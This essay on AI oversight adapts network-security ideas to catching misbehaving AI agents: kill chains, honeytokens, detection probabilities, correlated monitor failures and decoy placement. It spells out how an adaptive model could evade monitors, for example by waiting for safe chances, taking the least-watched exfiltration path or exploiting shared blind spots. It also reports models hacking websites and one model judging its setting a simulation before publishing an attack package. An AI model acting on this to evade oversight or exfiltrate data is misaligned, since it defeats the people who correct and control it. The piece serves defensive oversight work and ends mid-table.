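# Designing oversight of AI so that one detection is enough

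## When one detection is enough to stop an attack

In computer security, the *defender's dilemma* is that a defender has to guard every way into a network, while an intruder needs only one. The *intruder's dilemma* is that, once inside, the intruder has to hide every trace, because the defender needs to notice only one. Overseers of AI systems would like a misbehaving model to face the intruder's dilemma. They would set alarms and traps along the way to any serious harm, so that a single *catch*, meaning a detection of misconduct that they can act on before the harm is complete, ends the attempt. Network administrators developed most of these techniques for use against people, before the AI systems in question existed.

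### The two dilemmas

In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (May 2009), the network-security writer Richard Bejtlich named the second problem the intruder's dilemma. He argued that a security team can start investigating after seeing one indicator, such as a login at a strange hour, without first reconstructing the whole break-in. Even a single compromised machine offers many indicators, and the chance of discovery rises as the intruder moves on to other machines. Bejtlich cautioned that defenders can detect only what they can see, and that the security team often does not own the computers it would need to watch.

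A month later, in *Incident Detection Paradigms*, Bejtlich addressed the objection that some intruders are too crafty to detect. He thought it generally impossible for an intruder to hide perfectly, continuously and indefinitely. He conceded that intruders who stay briefly and steal little are harder to find, but added that short stays and small thefts are good for the defence anyway. That answer is reasonable when the loss grows with the amount stolen, as it does in most espionage, but poor when one short act does all the damage, such as deleting a company's only backups.

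### Any one opening, or every one of several steps

The logic of both dilemmas can be drawn as a tree, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier did for a safe in *Attack Trees* (1999). A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut through the metal, or arrange beforehand for the safe to be badly installed. Any of these will do, so Schneier joins them with "or". To get the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to listen in and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so Schneier joins those two steps with "and". An "or" attack is possible if any branch is possible and costs as much as the cheapest branch, while an "and" attack is possible only if every part is possible and costs the sum of the parts.

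Writing O for an opening and S for a step, the two structures are:

- harm = O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ
- harm = S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ

A defender has to close all n openings to prevent an "or" harm, which can happen through any one of them, but only has to stop one of n steps to prevent an "and" harm, which requires all of them.

Most real attacks mix the two, with several alternative routes and several steps on each. A better lock closes only one route, so the thief can switch to a saw. But if an alarm rings while the thief is still at the lock, and a guard comes, that one catch closes every route, including those the defender never thought of. This works only if somebody responds and the thief's chosen route has an alarm on it, which is a reason to put alarms on steps that many routes share. The alarm must also ring before the thief empties the safe. That is the *irreversible step*, the point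 in a harmful plan after which a catch no longer prevents the harm, though it may still help the police.

### The kill chain

In 2011 three analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin applied this reasoning to espionage over computer networks. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, divided an intrusion into seven stages:

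1. Reconnaissance: the intruder picks targets, for instance by collecting e-mail addresses from conference proceedings.
2. Weaponization: the intruder joins an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to a remote-control program and hides both in an ordinary-looking file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target by e-mail, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the hidden code runs.
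5. Installation: the remote-control program settles on the machine, so that the intruder keeps access.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the intruder runs and begins to take orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder copies data out, damages it, or moves on to other machines.

They called the sequence a "kill chain", a term from military targeting for a process that is interrupted if any one link fails. The intruder must complete all seven stages, so one effective countermeasure at any stage stops the attack. They therefore concluded that such aggressors have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to what most people in the field believed.

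Their evidence is a case from March 2009. On March 3 five people received an e-mail about an aeronautics conference, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet repaired. The next day the same sender sent a similar e-mail about a missile-defence conference. Analysts took both apart and recorded what they found at each stage. On March 23 a third e-mail arrived with the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". It had a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file exploiting a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about, so there was nothing to recognise at the exploitation stage. But the defenders stopped it because the intruder had connected from the same internet address as on March 4, disguised the file with the same algorithm, and packed the same remote-control program inside.

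The case shows how a brilliant move at one stage of an attack can fail because of a lazy one at another. But the defenders picked it from their own files, and the intruder happened to reuse equipment. Hutchins and colleagues base their argument on such reuse, which keeps the intruder's costs down but makes every repeated component a liability. They wanted analysts to dissect even failed attacks, since a blocked e-mail might contain a new exploit that would later arrive by another route. An intruder who tries only once, with tools nobody has seen, gives defenders much less to work with. Detecting an attack late in the chain also means that all the earlier defences have already failed.

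### Burglar alarms, decoys and other terms

The Lockheed Martin analysts looked for traces of attackers they had met before. In Tenable's *Your APT Anti-Hype*, the security engineer Marcus Ranum recommended a method that can also catch unfamiliar attackers. He advised listing the events that should never happen on a network and watching for those. A burglar alarm in an empty house works the same way, treating any movement as an intrusion because nobody should be inside. If a company's web server never requests a whole database table at once, a small program can scan the logs for that request. If staff are home by ten, an office computer that opens new connections at three in the morning is worth investigating. Ranum had found that one of his own machines tried to reach a non-existent address fewer than five times a month, so a sudden run of such failures would point to someone probing the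 network. The drawback is that this kind of alarm shows that something is wrong but not what it is.

A *tripwire* is a fixed rule of this sort that raises an alarm or stops a system when a forbidden event occurs. The gate at a shop door that sounds when a tagged coat goes through is a tripwire. A *monitor* is a person or program that reads a system's activity and judges what looks suspicious, as a store detective does when watching security screens. Either can raise a *false alarm*, which is an alarm set off by legitimate behaviour. Ranum's example is the family dog that walks past the motion detector. His own dogs lived outside, so he could set his alarm to go off at any movement in the house. He suggested that other owners might do better with a switch in the lid of the jewellery box.

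Few events on a busy system are truly forbidden, but defenders can create more by planting decoys. A *decoy* looks useful but has no legitimate use, so touching it signals misconduct. Map-makers have reportedly drawn towns that do not exist so that they could tell when a rival had copied their map. A *honeypot* is a whole decoy system or situation that invites misconduct and records it, such as an unlocked car that police leave on a street with a camera inside. A *honeytoken*, also called a canary token, is a small decoy item such as a fake password, key or file. The standard example, from a 2003 paper for Symantec, is a hospital record in the name of John F. Kennedy. The hospital has no such patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably browsing out of curiosity.

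Lance Spitzner, who did much to popularise honeypots, described their main weakness in *Honeypots* (2003). A honeypot records only what touches it, so an attacker who goes straight to the real machines never appears in its logs. Decoys produce few false alarms but can miss many attacks.

### From fake files to tripwires for AI

The best-known early decoy worked on a single intruder. In August 1986, the accounting program at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California failed to balance its books because somebody had created a user account without a billing address. That one discrepancy led to an investigation that lasted nearly a year, which Stoll (1988) described in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped run the laboratory's computers, let the intruder carry on and recorded every keystroke on printers attached to the incoming lines. The printers were outside the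 computers, so even an intruder with full control of the system could not see them.

The intruder kept disconnecting before telephone engineers could trace the call beyond a particular German city. So the laboratory created fake files that looked like memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and set an alarm to report anyone who opened them. The intruder found the files and read for more than an hour, which gave the engineers time to complete the trace. Some months later, someone in the United States wrote to a secretary who existed only in the fake files, asking for more documents.

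The staff had to keep the plan secret from the intruder. He searched their e-mail, so they discussed the case by telephone and in meetings, and planted a few false messages to make him feel safe. False alarms were also a problem, because each alert set people to work on two continents.

Stoll's account also contains a warning about the intruder's dilemma. Over ten months the man tried about 450 computers and got into more than 30, and almost nobody outside Berkeley detected him. Several military bases had noticed intruders coming in by telephone but had not bothered to trace them. The intrusions left traces, which people sometimes noticed, but this did not lead to a catch when nobody responded.

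The word "honeytoken" dates from February 2003. Spitzner had argued on an intrusion-detection mailing list that an organisation receiving 5,000 alerts a day from its ordinary sensors might get only five or ten from a honeypot, nearly all worth acting on (the figures were illustrative, not measured). Augusto Paes de Barros (2003), in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, replied by asking why the decoy had to be a computer when it could be an account or a document, and called such items honeytokens. The same day, Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded the idea to a second list, for honeypot enthusiasts. By April, Paes de Barros (2003), in *Honeytokens and detection*, had noted two problems with it. Honeytokens that everyone knows about are of little use, so he thought each company should invent its own. A fake row in a database also sets off the alarm whenever an innocent program reads the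 entire table. The technique lasted despite these problems, and Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Document-Seeding Tactics Echo Decades-Old Hacker-Hunting Trick* describes an FBI programme that mixes decoy data into companies' files, much as Stoll did.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary, describes developers testing a system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses some boundary, perhaps with a honeypot to tempt it across. One of Bostrom's examples was a fake network port connected to a shutdown switch. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists three things a tripwire might monitor: attempts to break out of confinement, sudden jumps in ability, and suspicious changes in the system's internal processing, such as in how it represents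 its goals. Bostrom worried that an advanced AI might get around a tripwire in a way nobody had foreseen. He also worried that developers might lose patience with repeated interruptions and weaken the tripwires themselves, which could happen even if the AI weren't very capable.

### How an AI model differs from a human intruder

A company that puts an AI model to work gives it an account, a task, and often permission to read files and run programs, so the model doesn't have to break in. It starts near the seventh stage of the kill chain, and the defender loses most of the earlier chances to catch it. The closest human parallel is a dishonest employee. This is encouraging for decoys, since the paper for Symantec described honeytokens primarily as a defence against trusted insiders, who have the access and local knowledge to look for valuable things. Burglar alarms look less promising because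 they rely on events that should never happen, and broad permissions leave few of those.

A model also runs in many copies at once. Thousands of copies can meet thousands of opportunities to attack, and the defender has to watch them all. But the copies share the same trained parameters, so catching one is evidence about how every other copy would act in the same situation, whereas an employer who catches one employee stealing learns little about the rest of the staff. The Lockheed Martin argument depends on attackers repeating themselves, which a careful human spy might avoid but which is partly inherent in running copies of the same model.

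Stoll could keep his trap secret by staying off e-mail. Developers of language models should assume that a capable model knows such traps exist, because it was trained on enormous amounts of public text, some of which explains honeypots in detail. But they can still keep a particular fake key and its location secret. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, feared that an AI with full control of its own hardware would remove or bypass its tripwires. They proposed security boundaries inside the system to keep the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning their details.

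The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI may be patient. An *adaptive model*, one that knows it may be watched and can change its behaviour accordingly, could behave well for as long as it expects to be caught and act only when it sees a safe chance. Babcock and colleagues describe an AI that avoids human attention until it is confident of being beyond control. While it waits, it leaves none of Bejtlich's indicators, because it has done nothing wrong yet, and its record looks the same as that of a model with no bad intentions. Waiting does hold the model back, since the harm does not happen in the meantime. Spitzner had noticed a similar effect on human attackers, who may leave an organisation alone if they know that some of its machines are honeypots but not which ones. They are deterred only as long as they cannot tell the honeypots from the real machines.

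## Listing the steps a harmful plan needs and computing the chance of a catch

Before overseers can place an alarm, they need to know which steps a harmful plan must include. They start by naming one harm, listing each way an AI system could cause it, and estimating the chance of catching each one before the irreversible step. The calculation is short, but it assumes that different detectors miss different things, which is often untrue.

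### Drawing the map

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have a standard method for this. Rodriguez (2007), in *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, taught trainees to divide a site into nested areas, from the land outside the fence to the vault, and to list every way across each boundary, such as a gate, a door or a wall. A path to the target consists of one crossing at each boundary, and a typical site has hundreds of paths. For each crossing, the analyst notes what could detect an intruder there and how long crossing would take.

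The same can be done for an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by running programs and using accounts. Suppose a company has an agent that answers customers' billing questions, and the harm to prevent is that the agent copies the whole customer database to a machine outside. One path goes through the database itself:

| Step | What it leaves visible |
|---|---|
| 1. Find out where the company keeps the full records | Searches unrelated to any customer's question |
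| 2. Fetch a password that the task does not require | An entry in the password store's log |
| 3. Request the whole table | One very large database query |
| 4. Save and compress the records | A big new file |
| 5. Disguise the file as a routine backup | Contents that do not match the file's name |
| 6. Connect to a machine outside | An unfamiliar address in the network log |
| 7. Send the file | A surge of outgoing traffic |

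Sending the file is the irreversible step, because nobody can recall the data once it has arrived. An alarm on any of the six earlier steps could allow someone to stop the transfer.

Other paths are shorter. The agent could collect records while answering ordinary questions, put them on a hidden sheet of a spreadsheet, and ask an employee to forward the spreadsheet to a supplier. That path has three steps before the employee presses "send". If the agent already has permission to read the records and write to customers, it could attach the records to an ordinary e-mail. This takes a single, irreversible step, so a monitor helps only if it reads each message before the message leaves.

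Listing the evidence each step leaves often shows that there are few ways to detect the last steps. Hutchins and colleagues made such a table for the seven stages of their kill chain. For the last stage, when the attacker takes the data, the only means of detection they listed was an audit log, which people usually read afterwards.

AI developers have begun to publish lists of paths too. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models names eight (summarised in *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, 2026), including hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, poisoning the data that will train later models, and copying the model's own parameters to outside computers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the list useful but objected to the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. He argued that explaining why eight foreseen paths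 are safe is weak evidence about an unforeseen ninth. The objection applies to any such list, since the figures computed from it cover only the paths on it.

### The chance of at least one catch

Let pᵢ be the chance that step i leads to a catch. The agent then gets past that step with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the detectors succeed or fail independently of each other, the agent gets past all n steps with a probability equal to the product of these terms, so

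P(at least one catch) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a plan needs six steps and overseers have a 30% chance of detecting each one, the agent goes undetected with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The overseers therefore catch it 88% of the time, compared with 30% for a one-step plan.

Each pᵢ has to include every stage between the event and an overseer who can act on it. The Sandia course multiplies three probabilities: that a sensor reacts, that its signal reaches someone, and that this person recognises it as real. If a monitor flags 60% of thefts and a reviewer dismisses half of those flags, p is 30%. For the military bases that noticed Stoll's intruder but did not try to trace him, p was close to zero even though their sensors were good.

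Timing matters just as much. In an example from *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a saboteur wants to destroy a pump, and the guards need 120 seconds to arrive.

| Action | Time needed | Chance of detection | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 6 s | 10% | 308 s |
| Get through the outer door | 84 s | 60% | 224 s |
| Get through the wall | 120 s | 70% | 104 s |
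| Get through the inner door | 84 s | 90% | 20 s |
| Destroy the pump | 20 s | certain | none |

Only the detectors at the fence and the outer door count, so the chance of stopping the saboteur is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 64%. An alarm at the wall leaves only 104 seconds, so the guards would arrive after the pump was broken. Counting the first four detectors would give 99%, but would wrongly include detections that come too late. The course calls the outer door the *critical detection point*, the last place where a detection leaves enough time to respond before the irreversible step. If the guards could arrive within 40 seconds, the wall's detector would also count, and the chance would rise to 89% without any new equipment.

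This is a severe constraint for AI agents. If the billing agent can complete the database path in two minutes and a reviewer takes ten minutes to look at an alert, none of the six alarms comes in time and the 88% chance of a catch falls to zero. Overseers should also measure the remaining time at the agent's top speed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) advises designers to assume that an intruder will be stealthy until detected and will then stop trying to hide. Unlike a fence, software can hold an action until somebody approves it, however long that takes.

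### The weakest path

If each step has a 30% chance of detection and alarms come in time, the chance of a catch is 88% on the database path, 66% on the spreadsheet path and 30% on the e-mail path. A capable model with access to these figures takes the e-mail path, so the company's chance of catching this harm is 30%. The Sandia course likewise rates a whole site by the path with the lowest chance of a catch, presuming that the adversary can find it.

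Raising every detector on the database path from 30% to 50% would therefore increase the chance of a catch on that path to 98% without changing the company's overall chance. Adding a second, independent 30% check on outgoing mail would raise the chance to 51% for both the e-mail path and the company as a whole. Overseers should therefore work next on whichever path currently has the lowest chance of a catch. If they can't add a check there, they can sometimes make the plan require more steps, for example by removing the agent's permission to attach files.

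For computer networks, programs can list the possible steps of an attack and find the attacker's best plan. *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) models a television company's network, simplified from one that the Swedish Defence Research Agency had used in an exercise. The model's graph has 61 possible actions, each with a cost and a chance of success, and an algorithm works out the plan a rational attacker would follow. No comparable tool can list everything a persuasive AI agent might do with an e-mail account.

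AI developers are also less able to rule out harm from short plans. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that would need Claude Opus 4 to perform reliably and evade detection over a long period, but less against harms that could result from one-off actions.

### Shared blind spots

The formula multiplies the chances of slipping past each detector, which is only right if the detectors are independent. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of misconduct that several detectors all miss for the same reason. Suppose that 20% of plans are invisible to every detector, perhaps because the agent writes in a code that no monitor can read, and that each detector still catches 30% of plans on average. It must then catch 37.5% of the visible ones, since 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. Over n steps the chance of a catch is

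0.8 × (1 − 0.625ⁿ)

| Steps | Independent detectors | With a 20% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 6 | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% |

Testing the detectors one at a time would not reveal the difference between the two columns, because every detector scores 30% in both. But the chance of a catch in the right-hand column can't exceed 80%, however many steps are added. That limit assumes the model picks its plan without knowing what the detectors miss. A model that does know will always pick a plan the detectors can't see, so the chance of catching it is zero.

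Small shared blind spots matter most when the failure rate calculated by assuming independence is very low. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of techniques that each fail 10% of the time. Ten independent layers would all fail together once in ten billion times. If there is also a 1% chance of something that defeats all ten at once, the stack fails about 1% of the time, no better than the single technique. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) makes the same point about safety barriers at particle accelerators, where a fairly small common cause can account for most of the chance that two good barriers fail together.

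### How often detectors miss the same things

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different detectors miss the same harmful actions by AI agents, using 1,119 example actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The detectors were a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language models that judged each action. Two of these judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.1% of harmful actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one judge both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Adding a judge from a different company was not clearly better than adding one from the same company.

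A detector's individual score was a poor guide to what it added to the others. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Overseers should therefore test a new detector on the cases that existing ones miss.

Rules and language models probably complement each other because they work so differently, but Yang gives two reasons not to rely on this. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set of cloud-computing cases they had not been written for. Also, no adversary was trying to get past the detectors, and a model that has learned the rules can phrase an action so that none of them matches.

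Language models also make overlapping errors outside security. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. Exam questions and forecasts are only indirect evidence about monitors, but they suggest that replacing weak monitors with strong ones could make the remaining blind spots more alike.

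Kim and colleagues also simulated a case close to the 80% ceiling, in which twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% had none. Being ranked by nineteen more firms did very little to help these applicants, though some of them may have been unsuitable, so not all of the 20% is error.

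How overseers combine detectors also affects the chance of a catch. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. Overseers who need only one detection can investigate whenever any monitor flags a problem, though this will produce more false alarms.

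Designers can also choose monitors that are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored pairs of models on how often they gave the same wrong answer, and its examples ranged from 0.465 down to 0.021. It is more dependable to have each monitor watch something different. One monitor might read what the billing agent writes while a simple counter measures how much data leaves the network. Even if the agent's writing persuades the first monitor that nothing is wrong, the counter still measures the same number of bytes.

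The overlap can begin before any monitor is running. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test, and warns that the defender may miss a flaw the builder introduces and the tester may never look for it. It cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of the versions failed in the same places.

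### Many copies of one model

Applying the formula to many copies of one model is misleading when a single success does irreversible harm. If ten copies each try the e-mail path, with a 30% chance of a catch each time, the chance of catching at least one is 97%. But the first attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding, and if one stolen database is enough to do the damage, catching the fourth copy is too late. Extra attempts do help the overseers when the harm builds up over many of them, as it would if a model had to spoil hundreds of experiments to mislead a research programme.

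According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 report argues separately about reversible harms and irreversible ones, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. For reversible harms, the argument has four steps: a misaligned model would probably try many times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and Anthropic would then deal with the problem.

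Mowshowitz doubted the third link, citing a recent case at Anthropic. The company's models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The delay was roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. By the formula, if the runs had been independent and each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of alerting somebody, the chance of nobody noticing would have been less than one in a million, so the runs presumably went unnoticed for a shared reason.

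Copies of a model share the same parameters, so they are equally skilled at avoiding detection. If there is a one-in-five chance that the model has learned to fool a particular monitor, there is the same chance that every copy can fool it. The monitor therefore has at most an 80% chance of catching at least one copy, however many the overseers watch. The similarity between copies helps the overseers only once they have caught one.

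### When misconduct stops paying

A high chance of a catch may also discourage a model from trying. Let G be what the model would gain from success, L what it would lose if caught, and p the chance of a catch. An attempt is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. The two are equal at the *break-even catch probability*:

p* = G / (G + L)

When the chance of being caught is above p*, the expected loss from misconduct exceeds the expected gain. If the gain equals the loss, p* is 50%, and if the gain is nine times the loss, p* is 90%. Durkota and colleagues gave their attacker a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target and a penalty of 200 for being detected, which puts p* at 83%, ignoring the cost of the attack and the chance that it fails for other reasons. Consistent with this, the attacker in one of their solutions targeted a computer that had a 50% chance of being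 a honeypot.

An agent with those stakes would avoid the database path, where the chance of being caught is 88%, and take the e-mail path. If the detectors had the 20% blind spot, the chance of being caught would never exceed 80%, even for an agent that could not tell which plans were invisible to them, so no number of extra steps on the database path would deter it.

An adaptive model may wait for a better opportunity. If waiting is worth V to the model, it should act now only when p is below (G − V)/(G + L). With the same reward and penalty and a V of 400, that threshold drops from 83% to 50%. A model that waits behaves better today but is no safer. To choose its moment well, according to *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), it would need an accurate sense of how often overseers detect each kind of attempt. A model that underestimates p will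 attack when waiting would serve its goals better, and the overseers will usually catch it.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows G or L for a language model. A tax inspector can assume that most people want money and dislike fines, but a model might put an enormous value on a goal its developers never intended, which would push p* towards 100%. Having little to lose would do the same, for example if the model expects its developer to replace it next month regardless. But a model that cares about its other copies has a great deal to lose if catching one exposes them all.

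A model may also disregard what it would lose by being caught. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar recounts an incident that Anthropic described to Congress, in which its Mythos 5 model recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were a simulation. It would lose nothing by being caught in a simulation, so in its view L was zero and no catch probability below 100% would have deterred it. Detectors can still stop such a model, but only by catching it.

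## Placing decoys that only misconduct would touch

A decoy gives overseers another chance to catch misconduct on every path that leads past it, and spares them much of the work of judging what is suspicious. FDD (2021), a research institute in Washington, gives the example of a security team that receives alerts about two employees, Smith and Jones. The team has to investigate the alert about Smith, who may have had a good reason for the unusual activity, but it can respond at once to the alert about Jones, because Jones is a decoy and doesn't exist.

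### The procedure

Suppose the company with the billing agent wants to protect its customer database. On one path to the data, the agent fetches a password that its task does not require, so the company plants a fake password there:

1. **Choose something an intruder would want.** The company creates a fake login for the database and labels it as the administrator's.
2. **Put it where no legitimate task leads.** The fake login goes into the password store beside the real ones, but no program uses it and no employee's work calls for it.
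3. **Make contact raise an alarm.** The database server alerts a named person whenever anyone tries the login. The login opens nothing, so an intruder gains nothing by trying it.
4. **Record where it is.** A list gives each decoy's location, the date somebody planted it and the person who responds to its alarm. The company keeps the list where the agent cannot read it.
5. **Replace it when exposed.** After an alarm, or after somebody mentions the decoy in an e-mail, the company assumes that intruders can recognise it and plants a different one.

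The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American operators of power, water and other essential services, published similar advice in September 2026. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* that CISA wants each decoy to reflect what likely attackers do and to stand apart from normal behaviour. The organisation's existing monitoring must be able to detect contact with the decoy, and staff must have clear instructions for responding. CISA also suggests leaving "breadcrumbs", such as a saved connection or a mention in a document, that lead an intruder to the decoy. It recommends placing decoys where existing detection is weakest, which fits the earlier advice to work on the path where detection is least likely.

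### What makes a good decoy

In 2009 Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, listed seven properties and defined most of them as probabilities:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Believable | An intruder who compares the decoy with a random real document picks the real one only half the time, as if guessing |
| Enticing | An intruder is as likely to choose the decoy as a real document of the kind they want |
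| Conspicuous | Finding the decoy takes few actions (a file on the desktop takes none) |
| Detectable | Contact raises an alarm, ideally every time |
| Variable | Knowing all the earlier decoys does not help an intruder recognise the next one |
| Non-interfering | Legitimate users can reach their real documents as easily as before |
| Differentiable | A legitimate user can always tell the decoy from a real document |

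A decoy file needs a believable name, date and location more than believable contents, because an intruder usually has to open the file to read it, and opening it sets off the alarm. Decoys also need to vary, which is easier to get wrong. If a hundred decoys contain the same sentence, an intruder who discovers one can find the other ninety-nine with a single search.

Voris, Jermyn and colleagues added two properties in *Bait and Snitch*, stealth and shelf life. Stealth means the intruder should not notice the alarm. Shelf life matters because a document dated yesterday attracts a thief who wants the latest figures, but loses its appeal as newer files appear, so somebody has to keep refreshing it.

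A decoy has to fool intruders but be obvious to legitimate users. This is possible against an outsider who has stolen an employee's password, because the employee knows which files are real and the outsider does not. It is much harder against a dishonest employee, who also knows which files are real. Bowen and colleagues left tests on such employees to future work. They thought decoys should work like encryption, where an attacker who knows the method is still helpless without the key, but conceded that nobody had worked out how to achieve this against highly privileged users.

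### Honeyfiles

Yuill, Feer and colleagues (2004), in *Deception for Computer Security Defense*, described the *honeyfile*, a bait file that ordinary office workers could set up themselves on a shared file server. Any user can turn one of their files into a honeyfile by adding it to a list. The server checks every request to open a file against the list and, if the file is on it, e-mails the owner the file's name and the address of the computer that opened it. A forwarding service can pass the message to the owner's phone, in case the intruder also controls the owner's computer. Because the alarm runs on the server, an intruder can't switch it off just by taking over the owner's computer.

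Yuill and colleagues relied on the owner's memory to prevent accidental openings. Someone who has never kept a partial list of passwords could name a honeyfile "complete-passwords.txt". The word "complete" reminds the owner that the file is a trap and makes it more attractive to a thief. The owner encrypts the real list and gives it a dull name, such as that of a printer driver. The owner could also keep several files named "passwords-01", "passwords-02" and so on, only one of which is real.

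Placement depends on how the intruder searches. People who browse tend to start at the top of a set of folders, so a honeyfile near the top is more likely to attract them. A thief who copies whole folders may not look at the names at all, so a forgettable system file works well there. The server can refresh the file's dates automatically. It can also refuse to open the file and return an ordinary "permission denied" message. The attempt still triggers the alarm, and the owner doesn't have to invent any contents.

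An intruder who records the owner's keystrokes can learn which files the owner uses and open only those. Yuill and colleagues also worried that an intruder could open every file and set off all the alarms at once. This would overwhelm an organisation that investigates alarms one at a time, but not one that cuts off access after the first. If no alarm goes off, there may have been no intruder, or the intruder may have avoided the honeyfiles.

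### Opening a decoy and using it

An alarm can go off when somebody opens a decoy or only when they use what is inside. Bowen and colleagues' trial shows how much this choice matters. They set up several computers with three imaginary users and filled the users' folders with real personal files, after changing the names. They added decoys with titles such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card". Then they pretended to be careless beginners and posted the computers' addresses and passwords on internet forums.

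Twenty visitors came in the first week, and almost all of them looked at decoys among the first few files they opened. But the alarms went off when someone tried the fake passwords, and only five visitors set one off. Three tried to log in to fake Gmail accounts, one changed the password of such an account, and one tried a fake university login. An alarm that went off when someone opened a decoy would have caught far more visitors, including people who were merely looking around. The researchers could not tell how many of the twenty were harmless.

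An alarm triggered by a login attempt may come too late if the harm is done once someone reads the data. It may still leave time to respond when the harm takes several more steps, and trying a fake password is much stronger evidence of misconduct than opening a file. The company could use both alarms and respond to them differently, for example by asking the employee about an opened file but imposing an immediate block after a login attempt.

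Bowen and colleagues also hid code in documents so that opening one contacts a server, wherever the document is. They sent such documents to volunteers and received a signal in 21 of 26 tests. Four of the five failures occurred when the volunteer used a program other than Adobe's reader or Microsoft Word, such as Google Docs. A thief could also use such a program, by accident or on purpose, or disconnect from the internet before reading. The honeyfile server does not have this weakness while the file is still on it, but it cannot detect anyone opening a copy elsewhere.

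### Legitimate activity that sets decoys off

People and programs can open a decoy file for reasons other than theft. Backup programs, virus scanners and programs that index files for searching read every file, including decoys. An employee who searches a whole folder for a word also opens the decoys in it. Owners forget which of their files are decoys and open them. Some employees open a file called "salaries" out of curiosity, which may break a rule but isn't the theft the decoy was meant to detect.

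Yuill and colleagues proposed exempting backup programs from the alarm and letting owners suspend it before a search. Each exemption gives an intruder a way past the alarm. For example, anyone who takes over the backup account can read the decoys unnoticed. An alternative is to use fake passwords and sound the alarm only when somebody tries to log in with one, so an indexer that reads the password doesn't set it off.

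Yuill and colleagues consider shared folders a poor place for honeyfiles because it is difficult to warn everyone who uses the folder and to investigate the alarms. Yet the worked example in CISA's guidance puts a decoy in a shared project folder. One of its suggested decoys is a spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx", which an honest member of the project might well open. The decoy would be less likely to cause false alarms in a part of the folder that nobody's current work requires. Voris and colleagues expected some extra false alarms whenever administrators plant new decoys, until users learn to recognise them.

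### How many decoys are enough

Suppose the company's password store holds 20 real logins and 5 fake ones, and an intruder who cannot tell them apart tries 4 at random. The first is real with probability 20/25. If it is, 19 of the remaining 24 are real, and so on. The chance of avoiding every decoy is

20/25 × 19/24 × 18/23 × 17/22 ≈ 0.38

so the intruder touches at least one decoy 62% of the time. In general, with R real logins, D decoys and t different logins tried, the chance of touching a decoy is

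1 − C(R, t) / C(R + D, t)

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from n. With 20 real logins, this gives:

| Decoys | 1 login tried | 4 logins tried | 8 logins tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% | 38% |
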